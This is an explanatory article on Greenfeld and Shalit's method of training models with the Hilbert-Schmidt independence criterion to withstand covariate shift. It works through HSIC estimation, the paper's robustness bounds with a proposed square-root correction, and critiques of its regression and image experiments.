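# Uri Shalit on robust learning under distribution shift with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

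## Covariate shift and a loss that makes errors independent of inputs

A machine learning model often does worse when people use it outside the place and time its training examples came from. One common reason is that the mix of cases has changed. Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, proposed preparing for such a change, without knowing what it will be, by training the model so that its errors are statistically independent of its inputs. As the loss, the quantity to be minimized in training, they used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, given suitable settings, is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

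Uri Shalit is an associate professor at Tel Aviv University. Shalit was at the Technion when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and works on machine learning and causal inference (using data to work out what causes what), much of it for health care.

### When the mix of inputs changes

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) examines how models trained at one hospital perform at others, using the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States. Ulichney and Coston trained models on patients from hospital 208, whose age and ethnic make-up was close to the average for the database. Each model used a patient's demographics, admission details and type of unit to predict whether a laboratory result would cross a clinical threshold. They then estimated the models' errors at other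 hospitals, including hospital 443, where patients tend to be younger, and hospital 283, where they tend to be older. The estimated error changed substantially between hospitals for low blood oxygen and for a hormone that rises in heart failure, but was more stable for two other tests.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) In the hospital case, the ages change, but a 70-year-old with a particular record has the same chance of an abnormal result at either hospital. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can test this assumption directly without labels from the new hospital. The training data come from the source distribution, and the data the model is used on come from the target distribution. The shift does the most harm when the target contains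 more of the inputs on which the model is weak. A model that errs mainly on patients over 80 can have a low average error at a hospital that has few of them.

The classical correction weights each training example by its density ratio, which is how much more or less likely its input is under the target distribution than under the source. Estimating these weights requires at least a sample of target inputs. Greenfeld and Shalit assume no target data, neither inputs nor labels, and call this unsupervised covariate shift. Their usage is stricter than elsewhere, where "unsupervised" often means that unlabelled target inputs are available. In a later talk, *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, Shalit (2022) listed classifying images in contexts unknown beforehand among the things machine learning could not yet do, and named health care as a field where the problem arises.

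Their starting point is a simple picture of how labels come about:

Y = f*(X) + ε, with ε independent of X.

X is the input, Y is the label, f* is the true relation between them, and ε is noise with the same distribution at every input. This assumption about the noise fails if, for example, outcomes are harder to predict for older patients. With enough data and a family of models that contains f*, one could learn f* itself, and covariate shift would not be a problem. Often the family does not contain f*, or there is too little data. Some error then remains, and it matters which inputs it affects.

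The residual of a model h is the label minus the prediction, Y − h(X). For f*, the residual is ε, which is independent of X. Greenfeld and Shalit therefore look for the h whose residuals are as nearly independent of X as possible. If the residual has the same distribution at every input, changing how often those inputs occur cannot change the average loss, so the model does exactly as well on the target as on the source. Approximate independence gives a weaker guarantee, which the paper's robustness bounds quantify.

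### Why zero correlation is not enough

Ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept already makes the residuals uncorrelated with the inputs on the training data, but they can still depend on the inputs because correlation measures only linear relations. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y is X² plus independent noise, the best straight line is flat at a height of 1/3, and its residuals are X² − 1/3 plus the noise. Their covariance with X is zero because the curve is symmetric, but on average they are higher near the ends of the range than in the middle. The line's predictions would therefore be too low for a population that moved towards the ends.

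Covariance can still reveal the problem if one transforms the variables first. In this example, the covariance of the residual with X² is 4/45, or about 0.09. More generally, two variables A and B are independent when s(A) and t(B) have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions s and t, a result that goes back to Alfréd Rényi in 1959. Kernels are useful here because nobody can check all such pairs one by one.

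A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. A common choice is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the points. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each kernel generates a set of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). These can be pictured as sums of bumps, each a weighted copy of the kernel centred on some point, together with the limits of such sums. Every function in the space has a norm that measures its complexity, so one with sharp swings has a larger norm than a gentle one of the same height. Some kernels, including the Gaussian exp(−d²), are universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*, proved that with universal kernels,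 two variables are independent if every function in the first variable's RKHS has zero covariance with every function in the second's.

Arthur Gretton, Olivier Bousquet, Alexander Smola and Bernhard Schölkopf introduced HSIC in the same year. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a full set of basis functions in each space, rather than searching for the pair of functions with the largest covariance. With a Gaussian kernel, that sum has infinitely many terms, but it reduces to averages of similarity scores between data points, which can be computed directly.

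### The estimate, and four data points

From n examples with inputs x and residuals r, the usual estimate of HSIC is

tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K is an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of inputs i and j. L is the corresponding matrix for the residuals, possibly with a different kernel. H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts each entry's row and column means and adds back the overall mean, which leaves similarity relative to the average. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the n² products of matching entries in the centred K and the centred L. This sum is large when examples with similar inputs also have similar residuals.

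This estimate has a bias of order 1/n, and its random error shrinks like 1/√n. Kalinke and Szabó (2024) proved in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* that, for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, no estimator converges faster than 1/√n in the worst case. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) recommends an unbiased version for small samples. Greenfeld and Shalit use the biased version, which is still common. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), for example, has the same formula.

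A four-point example shows how it works. The inputs are 0, 0, 1 and 1, each label equals its input, and both kernels are exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two values. The kernel equals 1 for two equal inputs and e⁻¹, about 0.368, for a 0 and a 1. After centring, the entries of K are 0.316 for equal inputs and −0.316 for different ones.

A model that always predicts 1 has residuals −1, −1, 0, 0. These differ by 1 exactly where the inputs do, so L equals K. Each of the sixteen products is 0.316², their sum is 1.598, and dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of 0.178. Predicting x/2 halves the gap between the residuals. The kernel value for unequal residuals is then 0.779, the centred entries of L shrink to ±0.111, and HSIC falls to 0.062. If the model predicts x − 0.01, every residual is 0.01, so every entry of L is 1. Centring turns these entries into zeros, so HSIC is 0.

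| Prediction | Residuals | HSIC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.178 | 0.5 |
| x/2 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| x − 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Squared error ranks the three models in the same order here. The two criteria part company when some inputs are rare.

### A loss from causal discovery

Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference*, were the first to fit a regression by minimising the HSIC between inputs and residuals. They wanted to tell causes from effects. If X causes Y with additive independent noise, a good fit of Y from X leaves residuals independent of X, but fitting X from Y generally leaves residuals that depend on Y. (A linear relation with Gaussian variables is one of the few exceptions.) Earlier work had fitted the curve with a method that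 assumes Gaussian noise and then tested the residuals with HSIC. Mooij and colleagues thought this inconsistent, because the approach benefits from non-Gaussian noise. Minimising HSIC requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, whereas squared error is the natural loss for Gaussian noise and absolute error for heavier-tailed Laplace noise.

Their demonstration used 300 points from the curve Y = X² with skewed noise drawn from a shifted exponential distribution. An HSIC test of the residuals gave a p-value of 0.55 for their method, 0.0010 for least squares and 0.0028 for Gaussian process regression, a flexible standard method. At their threshold of 0.01, a researcher using either standard method would have rejected the true causal direction. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the test uses the same statistic that the method minimises. On eight real pairs of variables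 from a 2008 competition, the new method found the right direction in six, found the wrong one in one, and rejected both directions in the last.

Greenfeld and Shalit examined how such a model performs when the inputs change, which Mooij and colleagues had not done. They also proved that minimising the loss on a finite sample is sound, derived bounds on the worst case over a class of covariate shifts, ran experiments with linear models and deep networks, and provided code.

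### Training with the HSIC-loss

Their Algorithm 1 is ordinary gradient descent with an unusual loss:

1. Draw a batch of m training examples at random.
2. Compute the residual of the current model on each example.
3. Compute two m-by-m kernel matrices, K from the inputs and R from the residuals.
4. Centre them and compute the loss, tr(KHRH)/(m − 1)².
5. Compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and move the model's parameters a small step the other way.

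These steps repeat until the loss settles. A final step then adds a constant to the model, equal to the mean training label minus the mean prediction. Without this step, the model's offset would be arbitrary, because HSIC depends only on the distances between residuals, and adding 5 to every prediction doesn't change those distances. In the four-point batch, x − 5 and x − 0.01 both have a loss of 0. The constant is computed from source data, so if the model's errors still depend on the input, the constant is right only for the source.

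Most losses sum one term per example, but this one compares examples in pairs, so the batch size m must be at least 2. The loss is also non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a suboptimal solution, as Mooij and colleagues warned. Random restarts may reduce this problem. In *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022) minimised the HSIC between residuals and instruments, which are variables that affect the label only through the inputs. They restarted from random parameters whenever a test still found dependence. In their simulations, the results nearly matched those of runs that started from the true parameters.

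The computation for a batch of size m grows with m², since each matrix has m² entries, or 1,024 for a batch of 32 and 16,384 for a batch of 128. On synthetic data with a linear model, Greenfeld and Shalit found that batches of 64 or 128 did considerably worse than batches of 32, even though the bias is of order 1/m and so shrinks as batches grow. They left the reason to future work.

Their settings suggest one possible cause. The data had 100 input variables, each uniform between −1 and 1, so the squared distance between two inputs is typically about 67. If the kernel was exp(−d²) on the raw inputs, as the stated width of γ = 1 implies, the similarity of any two different inputs is practically zero and K is effectively the identity matrix. The loss then equals (1 − q)/(m − 1), where q is the mean similarity of two different residuals in the batch and m is the batch size. It shrinks as the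 batch grows, so a fixed penalty on the size of the model's weights would count about four times as heavily relative to the loss at a batch size of 128 as at 32. They did use such a penalty, but its strength may not have been the same for every batch size, and only an experiment could settle whether this is the cause. When K is the identity, the loss also no longer compares residuals with inputs and only favours residuals that lie close together. Mooij and colleagues avoid this by setting the kernel's width to the median distance between data points.

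A batch size of 32 is not best for every problem. Greenfeld and Shalit trained on microscope images with batches of 128, and Saengkyongam and colleagues used 256.

### Why use it for classification

Additive noise is a natural assumption when the label is a quantity such as a temperature, but a strange one when it is a category. Greenfeld and Shalit therefore give an argument that does not require this assumption. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the prediction is the residual, up to a constant factor. A classification network produces raw scores (logits), which a further function turns into probabilities h(X). Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the correct class gets a low probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is also the residual, Y − h(X), up to sign, with Y coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

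The residual is thus the correction that standard training would apply at that input. If residuals are independent of X, these corrections have the same distribution in every region of the input space, so no subgroup needs its predictions shifted in a particular direction. Because the label Y is h(X) plus the residual, independence also means that X contains no information about Y beyond what h(X) contains.

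This is a reasonable motivation, but exact independence is usually impossible when class labels are uncertain. With two classes, the residual at x is either −h(x) or 1 − h(x), so two inputs with different predicted probabilities cannot have the same distribution of residuals unless their labels are certain.

### A rare input

Greenfeld and Shalit illustrate how their loss differs from standard losses with an example that can be worked by hand. The input X is 0 with a small probability and 1 otherwise, and the label equals the input. The learner chooses between h1, which always predicts 1, and h2, which predicts X − 0.01. They observe that when that probability is small enough, a standard loss selects h1, although it is completely wrong whenever X is 0, while the independence criterion selects h2.

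The mean squared error of h1 is ε, since it is off by 1 with that probability. For h2 it is always 0.01², or 0.0001. So h1 has the lower squared error only when ε is below 0.0001, that is, when fewer than one input in 10,000 is a 0. If ε is 0.00005, h1 has half the squared error of h2 on the source. If the two frequencies then swap, h1's error rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995, while h2's stays at 0.0001. Choosing h2 therefore gives up a little accuracy on the source but avoids a much larger error after the shift. The full Algorithm 1 avoids even that small loss, because its final constant turns x − 0.01 into x.

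The criterion ranks h1 and h2 correctly, but by a margin that is very hard to detect from data. With the kernel exp(−d²), the true HSIC of h1 is about 1.6ε², or 4 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.00005, and that of h2 is 0. Only about one in 600 batches of 32 contains an input of 0, and in such a batch h1 scores roughly 0.0016. In all other batches the inputs are identical, so centring reduces K to zeros, every model scores 0 however bad its predictions, and there is no gradient to follow. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 61% chance of containing no input of 0. The HSIC-loss can even out errors across inputs that appear in reasonable numbers in the training data, but inputs this rare give it almost no signal.

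## What the theory guarantees

Training rarely makes a model's residuals exactly independent of its inputs, so a useful guarantee has to cover models that come close. Greenfeld and Shalit prove several bounds on how badly such a model can do, in terms of its HSIC. The printed bounds lack a square root, which makes them far too low when HSIC is small. This section gives the corrected bounds and explains the correction after the first bound.

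### The rise in loss is a covariance

Theorem 6 concerns the worst target distribution in a large class. Let w(x) be the density ratio at input x, R the residual, and ℓ(R) any loss computed from it, such as R². Under covariate shift, the average loss on the target equals the average on the source with each input weighted by w. The weights average 1 over the source, so

E_target[ℓ(R)] − E_source[ℓ(R)]
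= E_source[w(X)ℓ(R)] − E_source[w(X)] · E_source[ℓ(R)]
= Cov(w(X), ℓ(R)).

Suppose a fifth of the patients at the source hospital are over 80, and a model's average loss is 3 on them and 1 on everyone else. At the target hospital, three fifths are over 80. The density ratio is then 3 for the older patients and 0.5 for the rest, and the average loss rises from 1.4 to 2.2. This increase of 0.8 equals the covariance of the density ratio and the loss at the source hospital.

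Nobody knows w before the target appears, but HSIC limits the covariance for every w and ℓ of bounded complexity at once. Let F and G be the RKHSs for inputs and residuals, and suppose that w has norm at most M_F in F and ℓ has norm at most M_G in G. Dividing each function by its cap gives two functions of norm at most 1, and no such pair has a covariance above √HSIC. The worst rise in average loss is therefore at most the product of the two caps and the root of the HSIC measured on the source:

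E_target[ℓ(R)] − E_source[ℓ(R)] ≤ M_F · M_G · √HSIC(X, R).

M_F describes how large a class of shifts one wants to cover, and the bound grows in proportion to it. Training does not use M_F. With the kernel exp(−d²), a function's value never exceeds its norm, so M_F = 10 excludes every target in which some input is more than ten times as common as in the source. It also excludes density ratios that change sharply between similar inputs.

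Greenfeld and Shalit compare Theorem 6 with a cruder bound, the largest value of |w − 1| times the average loss. For the true relation f*, the residuals are pure noise and HSIC is 0, so Theorem 6 correctly bounds the rise in loss at 0. The cruder bound is still proportional to the average loss that the noise causes.

The density ratio also has to exist, so the target cannot contain inputs that are impossible under the source. A model trained only on adults has no guarantee for children, however small its HSIC. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, note that if source and target have no inputs in common, no method can estimate the target average of an unknown function, even when both densities are known exactly. If target inputs are possible but rare in the source, more labelled examples are needed. In the standard analysis of kernel mean matching,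 a method that reweights source examples to resemble a sample of target inputs, Adil and Błasiok report that the number of labelled examples that suffices grows with the square of the largest density ratio.

### The missing square root

Greenfeld and Shalit use HSIC where the bound above uses √HSIC. All their robustness bounds rest on inequality (2) in their paper, which gives HSIC as an upper bound on the covariance of s(X) and t(R) for every s and t of norm at most 1. They credit the inequality to *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005), which defines HSIC as a squared norm.

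The norm is that of the cross-covariance operator, which extends the covariance matrix to all the functions in the two spaces. Like a matrix, the operator has singular values. The largest is the greatest covariance that two functions of norm at most 1, one from each space, can have. HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values, so √HSIC is at least as large as that covariance.

The printed inequality fails for a simple pair of binary variables. Let X and R each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree 55% of the time, which gives a covariance of 0.1. With linear kernels, the similarity of two values is their product, and the functions of norm at most 1 are s(x) = ax with a between −1 and 1. The greatest covariance is therefore 0.1, and HSIC is the square of the covariance, 0.01. The printed inequality would require 0.01 to be at least 0.1, but taking the square root of HSIC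 makes both sides 0.1. The inequality also fails on the same variables with the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two values, because HSIC is 0.0024 and the greatest covariance is 0.049.

Greenfeld and Shalit define HSIC as a squared norm, but a few lines earlier they write the norm itself as a sum of squares, which may be how the square root got lost. At least one later paper repeats the mistake. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) penalises the HSIC between a network's input and its hidden layers, and uses the same inequality to bound how far a small adversarial change to the input can move the output. Its formula for HSIC also gives the squared norm, so its two theorems need the square root too.

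The correction weakens the guarantee for small positive values of HSIC. An HSIC of 0.0001 limits the covariance to 0.01, a hundred times the printed figure. Every result for an HSIC of exactly 0 still holds, and the same model still has the lowest bound, because √HSIC rises whenever HSIC does.

### The average loss on a subgroup

Theorem 5 limits the average loss on any group that is large enough and that F can describe. Let A be a set of inputs with probability at least c under the source. Suppose that some function in F, with norm at most M_F, stays within δ of 1 on A and within δ of 0 everywhere else. For a non-negative loss ℓ with norm at most M_G,

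E[ℓ(R) | X in A] ≤ M_F · M_G · √HSIC / c + (1 + 2δ/c) · E[ℓ(R)].

The proof replaces the group with the function that approximates it, applies the covariance bound, and twice adds an error of δ times the average loss. Without HSIC, one knows only that the group's contribution to the loss cannot exceed the total, so the naive bound is E[ℓ(R)]/c.

For c = 0.1, δ = 0.01, an average loss of 0.5 and M_F · M_G = 10, the naive bound is 5, and Theorem 5 gives the following.

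| HSIC | Bound as printed | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.0001 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 3.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 10.60 |

As printed, the theorem beats the naive bound until HSIC reaches 0.044. After the correction it does so only below about 0.0019.

With a continuous kernel, Theorem 5 can help only with groups that a gap separates from the other inputs, such as those defined by a yes-or-no variable. This is because every function in F is then continuous and cannot jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If the group is patients with a blood pressure above 140, and pressure is a continuous measurement, the approximating function has to pass through the values in between. So δ is at least 1/2, which makes Theorem 5 worse than the naive bound. Theorem 6 suits blood pressure better because it covers targets in which higher pressures become gradually more common.

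### The distance from the true relation

The next results assume additive independent noise with mean zero, so that R = f*(X) − h(X) + ε. Theorem 3 limits how much the gap between the model and the true relation varies from input to input:

Var(f*(X) − h(X)) ≤ M_F · M_G · √HSIC(X, R).

The guarantee requires F to contain f* − h, with norm at most M_F, and G to contain the identity function t(r) = r, with norm at most M_G. The model family need not contain f*. The proof applies the covariance bound to f* − h and the identity function. Because the noise is independent of X, it adds nothing to the covariance of f*(X) − h(X) with R, so that covariance equals the variance of f*(X) − h(X).

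In the earlier rare-input example, the printed theorem's upper bound on the variance is about ten thousand times too low. For h1, the model that always predicts 1, the gap f* − h1 is −1 at the rare input and 0 at the other. The rare input has probability 0.00005, so the variance of the gap is about 0.00005, while HSIC is only 4 × 10⁻⁹. With the same kernel, both functions that the theorem needs have norm 1.075 on these two points, so M_F · M_G is 1.16. The printed bound is therefore below 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the corrected bound is 0.000073, which is above the true variance.

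Corollary 4 follows directly. If HSIC is 0, the variance is 0, and

h(X) = f*(X) + constant, with probability 1.

Corollary 7 combines Theorems 3 and 6 into a limit on the mean squared error (MSE) for every target that Theorem 6 covers. On the source, the MSE is the variance of f* − h, plus the square of its mean (the bias), plus the noise variance σ². Theorem 3 limits the variance, and Theorem 6, with squared error as the loss, limits the rise from source to target. Together they give

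MSE_target ≤ 2 · M_F · M_G · √HSIC + bias² + σ².

This requires G to contain the square function r² as well as the identity. If M_F · M_G = 10 and HSIC is 0.0001, the first term is 0.2, compared with 0.002 in the printed version. Algorithm 1 removes the bias, apart from sampling error, by adding a constant.

### What Gaussian kernels leave out

The bounds in Theorem 3 and Corollary 7 do not apply to residuals that range over an interval when the kernels are Gaussian, as they are in the experiments. Dette and Zhigljavsky review the relevant results in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem* (2021). Citing a 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann, they note that the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains no constant function except zero. Minh extended this in 2010 to all polynomials, which include the identity and the square.

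Greenfeld and Shalit try to allow for this by requiring only that the square lie in G "or its closure", meaning that functions in G can approximate it as closely as desired. Such approximations exist on a closed interval because Gaussian kernels are universal. But their norms grow without limit as the approximations improve, because if the norms stayed under some cap, the square would itself belong to the RKHS. Since M_G multiplies the bound, the bound becomes infinite.

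Adding a constant to a function does not change its covariance with any other function, so Theorem 6 only needs w and ℓ to lie in their spaces up to a constant. Without this allowance, the theorem with a Gaussian kernel on an interval would exclude even a target identical to the source, because the density ratio would be 1 everywhere and the kernel's space contains no nonzero constant functions. The theorem is therefore more general than Greenfeld and Shalit suggest. Their example of a shift outside their class has a source and a target on the positive integers with probabilities proportional to 1/k² and 1/(k + 1)². The density ratio is bounded, but its norm (here the root of the sum of its squared values) is infinite. Subtracting 2.55, the ratio's limit for large k, leaves a function with norm about 3.5, so the theorem does cover this shift.

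Ignoring constants also lets us use the loss 1 − exp(−r²) with the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²). This loss is a constant minus a single bump of norm 1, so M_G = 1 is enough. For a residual of 0.5 it equals 0.22, close to the squared error of 0.25, but for large residuals it levels off at 1. Theorem 6 therefore gives a guarantee against a shift that makes moderate errors more common, but none on the squared size of very large errors. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) includes the related fact that the Gaussian RKHS does contain polynomials multiplied by a suitable Gaussian factor. For instance, the function r · exp(−r²) is close to r near zero and falls back towards zero for large residuals.

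Corollary 4 holds for Gaussian kernels by a different argument. On a closed and bounded domain, zero HSIC implies that R is fully independent of X. The mean of R at input x is f*(x) − h(x), so this difference must be the same at every input.

For positive HSIC, a different residual kernel would make Theorem 3 and Corollary 7 usable. Karvonen (2021), in *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels*, relates whether a kernel's RKHS contains polynomials to how fast the kernel's Fourier transform decays. On a bounded set with an interior, the RKHS contains no non-zero polynomial if the decay is exponential, and every polynomial if the transform meets a condition of slower decay. The Fourier transform of the Laplace kernel exp(−|d|) decays slowly. For residuals between −1 and 1, the identity has norm 1.53 in the Laplace kernel's RKHS and the square has norm 1.59, so M_G = 1.6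 covers both. Another option is to add polynomial kernels to the Gaussian one. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) discusses sums of linear and Gaussian kernels for functions with both a linear and a smooth non-linear part. Adding a linear kernel puts the identity in the RKHS, and the square needs a quadratic kernel as well.

### Learning from a finite sample

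The bounds so far use the true HSIC on the source, which training can only estimate. According to Theorem 8, the estimate is close to the true value for every model in the family at once. This matters because training uses the same data to choose among them. With n examples and probability at least 1 − η,

|HSIC − estimate| ≤ 12 · C · L · R_n(H) + O(√(ln(1/η)/n)) for every h in H.

H is the model family and C is the largest value of the input kernel. L is the fastest rate at which the residual kernel changes with the predictions. The residual kernel must take values between 0 and 1. R_n(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the family can fit n random labels of −1 and 1. For linear models with bounded weights and inputs, both R_n(H) and the whole bound shrink like 1/√n.

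The printed proof has a gap, although a bound of this kind does hold. In the supplement, Greenfeld and Shalit argue that the HSIC estimate is accurate whenever the sample gives accurate estimates of both the average similarity between pairs of residuals and the average similarity between pairs of inputs. But reassigning the residuals to different inputs can change the HSIC estimate while leaving both sample averages unchanged. In the earlier four-point example, reordering the residuals from −1, −1, 0, 0 to −1, 0, −1, 0 lowers the estimate from 0.178 to 0.

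One can repair the proof by writing HSIC as an average, over groups of four random examples, of the similarity of two residuals times a weight that depends only on the inputs. Applying the usual Rademacher argument to separate groups of four then gives a bound of the same form, with different constants and n/4 in place of n in the complexity term.

The theorem shows that minimising the estimate works with enough examples, but it is too loose to certify a trained model. Take linear models whose weights and inputs have norm at most 1, with the kernel exp(−d²). The complexity is then at most 1/√n and L is 0.86, so with 10,000 examples the first term alone is 0.10. In the subgroup example, a bound of 1.6 required an HSIC of 0.0001, and getting the first term that low takes about ten billion examples. Without the square root in the bound, an HSIC of 0.01 would have seemed sufficient, which would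 have taken only about a million examples.

Held-out source data give a much better estimate of HSIC for a single finished model. The model does not depend on the data used to test it, so the complexity term disappears, and the error in √HSIC itself shrinks like 1/√n. With 10,000 held-out examples and kernels bounded by 1, that error is roughly 0.01, which still adds about 1 to the bound in the subgroup example.

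## What the experiments show

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how a trained model will perform after a shift, so the practical case for the HSIC-loss depends on experiments. Greenfeld and Shalit ran four in 2020, two on regression and two on image classification. In each, they trained models with different losses on a source distribution, then compared them on a target distribution not used in training.

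### Linear regression with three kinds of noise

The first test used artificial data in which the label was a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus noise. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1 in training and Gaussian in the target distribution. Greenfeld and Shalit fitted linear models to between 32 and 8,192 examples, using squared error, absolute error or the HSIC-loss. They drew the noise from a Gaussian, a Laplace or a shifted exponential distribution and ran each setting 20 times.

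The HSIC-loss did about as well as squared error when the noise was Gaussian and about as well as absolute error when it was Laplace. These are the natural losses for each kind of noise, and the HSIC-loss matched them without information about which kind was present. It did better on the target distribution than losses that did not suit the noise, mainly in small samples.

That is decent evidence about noise but weak evidence about covariate shift. Suppose a fitted model's weights are off by a vector δ. On the source, where each input has variance 1/3, this error adds ‖δ‖²/3 to the mean squared error. If the target inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a common variance v, it adds v‖δ‖². Ignoring small errors in the constant, the shift then multiplies every model's excess error by the same factor, 3v, so it cannot change which model is best. The true relation was also linear, so the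 model family contained it, but the method is most needed when the family does not contain the true relation.

The theorems also don't cover this target distribution, because they require every target input to be possible under the source distribution. Even a Gaussian with the same variance as the training inputs would put at least one of the 100 input values outside the training range of −1 to 1 in 99.98% of examples. This did no harm here because a linear model with the right weights is correct for every input.

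### Bike rentals in an unseen season

The second test used 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The inputs were temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. Greenfeld and Shalit trained linear models on three seasons of a year and tested them on the fourth, doing this for each season of both years, or eight cases in total. They compared the HSIC-loss with least squares and with two methods designed for changing conditions.

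One competitor was anchor regression, which needs an extra variable, the anchor, that marks the source of differences within the training data. It adds a penalty to the squared error for the part of the residuals that the anchor can predict. According to *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026), when the anchor is a group label, the penalty controls the difference between the groups' average residuals. *Anchor regression* (2018), which introduced the method, used the same rental data and treated each day as a group. The method works only if future differences resemble those between the training groups. The other was the surgery estimator of Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, which starts from a causal graph of the problem and avoids relying on relations that the user expects to change. Unlike these methods, the HSIC-loss doesn't require groups or a causal graph.

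Greenfeld and Shalit reported the variance of the residuals in the held-out season. The HSIC-loss had the lowest variance, or tied for it, in six of the eight cases, but its worse results in the other two cancelled those gains. Its average over all eight was 29.9, the same as least squares and anchor regression, while the surgery estimator averaged 30.6. In the hardest season, the HSIC-loss had a slightly lower variance than least squares, 40.8 compared with 41.7.

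Residual variance can understate a model's error here because it excludes any constant error. If a model trained on the warmer seasons overestimated every winter count by 3 units on the scale of these figures, its mean squared error would rise by 9 but its residual variance would not change. Such an error is quite plausible, because the final constant in Algorithm 1 comes from source data alone, and people may cycle less in January than in October at the same temperature, which would also break the covariate-shift assumption. A table of mean squared errors would have shown how much this matters.

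### Rotated digits

For the third test, Greenfeld and Shalit trained networks on 10,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction. They tried a convolutional network and fully connected networks with two or four hidden layers, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Accuracy fell a lot for all three types of network, but less with the HSIC-loss than with cross-entropy.

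The repeats and the variety of networks make this more convincing than a single comparison. It is still hard to attribute the result to the theory, because almost no upright training image looks like a digit turned by 40 degrees, so the density ratio that the theorems rely on doesn't exist. The HSIC-loss may have improved these networks in some other way, for example by discouraging overconfident fits. If the change is known in advance to be a rotation, the obvious remedy is to add rotated copies to the training set.

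### Cells under a different microscope

The last of the four tests involved a shift that arose in a laboratory. Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, published 132,209 images of mouse cells, each stained with one of seven fluorescent proteins that light up different parts of the cell. The task is to identify the protein. The 41,456 training images come from four plates of cells per class, and there are four test sets:

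- Test1 is a random sample from the training plates.
- Test2 comes from the same plates but from different wells, near the plates' edges.
- Test3 comes from plates imaged on other days, in most classes months later.
- Test4 comes from plates imaged on another day and under a different microscope.

Greenfeld and Shalit trained DeepLoc, an 11-layer convolutional network that Lu and colleagues had also used, once with cross-entropy and once with the HSIC-loss. The table compares the accuracies of the two resulting models with those of two of the 2019 baselines.

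| Classifier | Test1 | Test4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc, HSIC-loss (2020) | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| DeepLoc, cross-entropy (2020) | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepLoc, cross-entropy (2019) | 98.8% | 94.6% |
| Logistic regression on DeepLoc's features (2019) | 98.9% | 95.9% |

In the 2020 runs, the HSIC-loss beat cross-entropy by 1.5 points on Test4 and by 0.8 points on Test1, which had no distribution shift. The relative gain was larger on Test1, where the error rate halved, than on Test4, where it fell by a quarter. So part of the benefit is that the HSIC-loss produced a better classifier in general.

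The comparison has other weaknesses. Greenfeld and Shalit used a different learning rate for the HSIC-loss and gave no error bars. Lu and colleagues trained the same network with cross-entropy and scored 0.8 points higher on Test4 than Greenfeld and Shalit did, which is half of the HSIC-loss's gain. They gained a further 1.3 points by keeping the network's features and replacing only the final classifier with logistic regression. This result beats the HSIC-loss on Test4, so Greenfeld and Shalit's description of their results as state of the art is wrong for that test set. On Test3 the description holds narrowly, at 93.4% against 93.2% for the best baseline.

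A single accuracy figure also can't show whether the HSIC-loss evens out errors across kinds of input. Lu and colleagues found that on Test4 the DeepLoc classifiers recognised every class more than 97% of the time except the early endosome (a small sorting compartment in the cell), which they recognised 68.4% of the time. That class alone accounts for about 4.5 points of error when all seven classes count equally. If the HSIC-loss does even out errors, accuracy on early endosomes should improve, and an improvement of about 10 points there would be enough to produce the whole 1.5-point gain. Accuracies for each class would have shown whether this happened.

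The shift in this dataset may also not be covariate shift. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, point out that the label causes the image here, because someone chooses a protein and the protein determines what lights up. The day, plate and microscope then alter the picture, possibly in different ways for different proteins. The most likely protein for an ambiguous image could therefore depend on the microscope, which covariate shift rules out. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers mostly mistook early endosomes for the endoplasmic reticulum on Test3 and for the Golgi apparatus on Test4. A model whose residuals are independent of its inputs on the source data is not guaranteed to withstand this kind of change.

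### A second group's test

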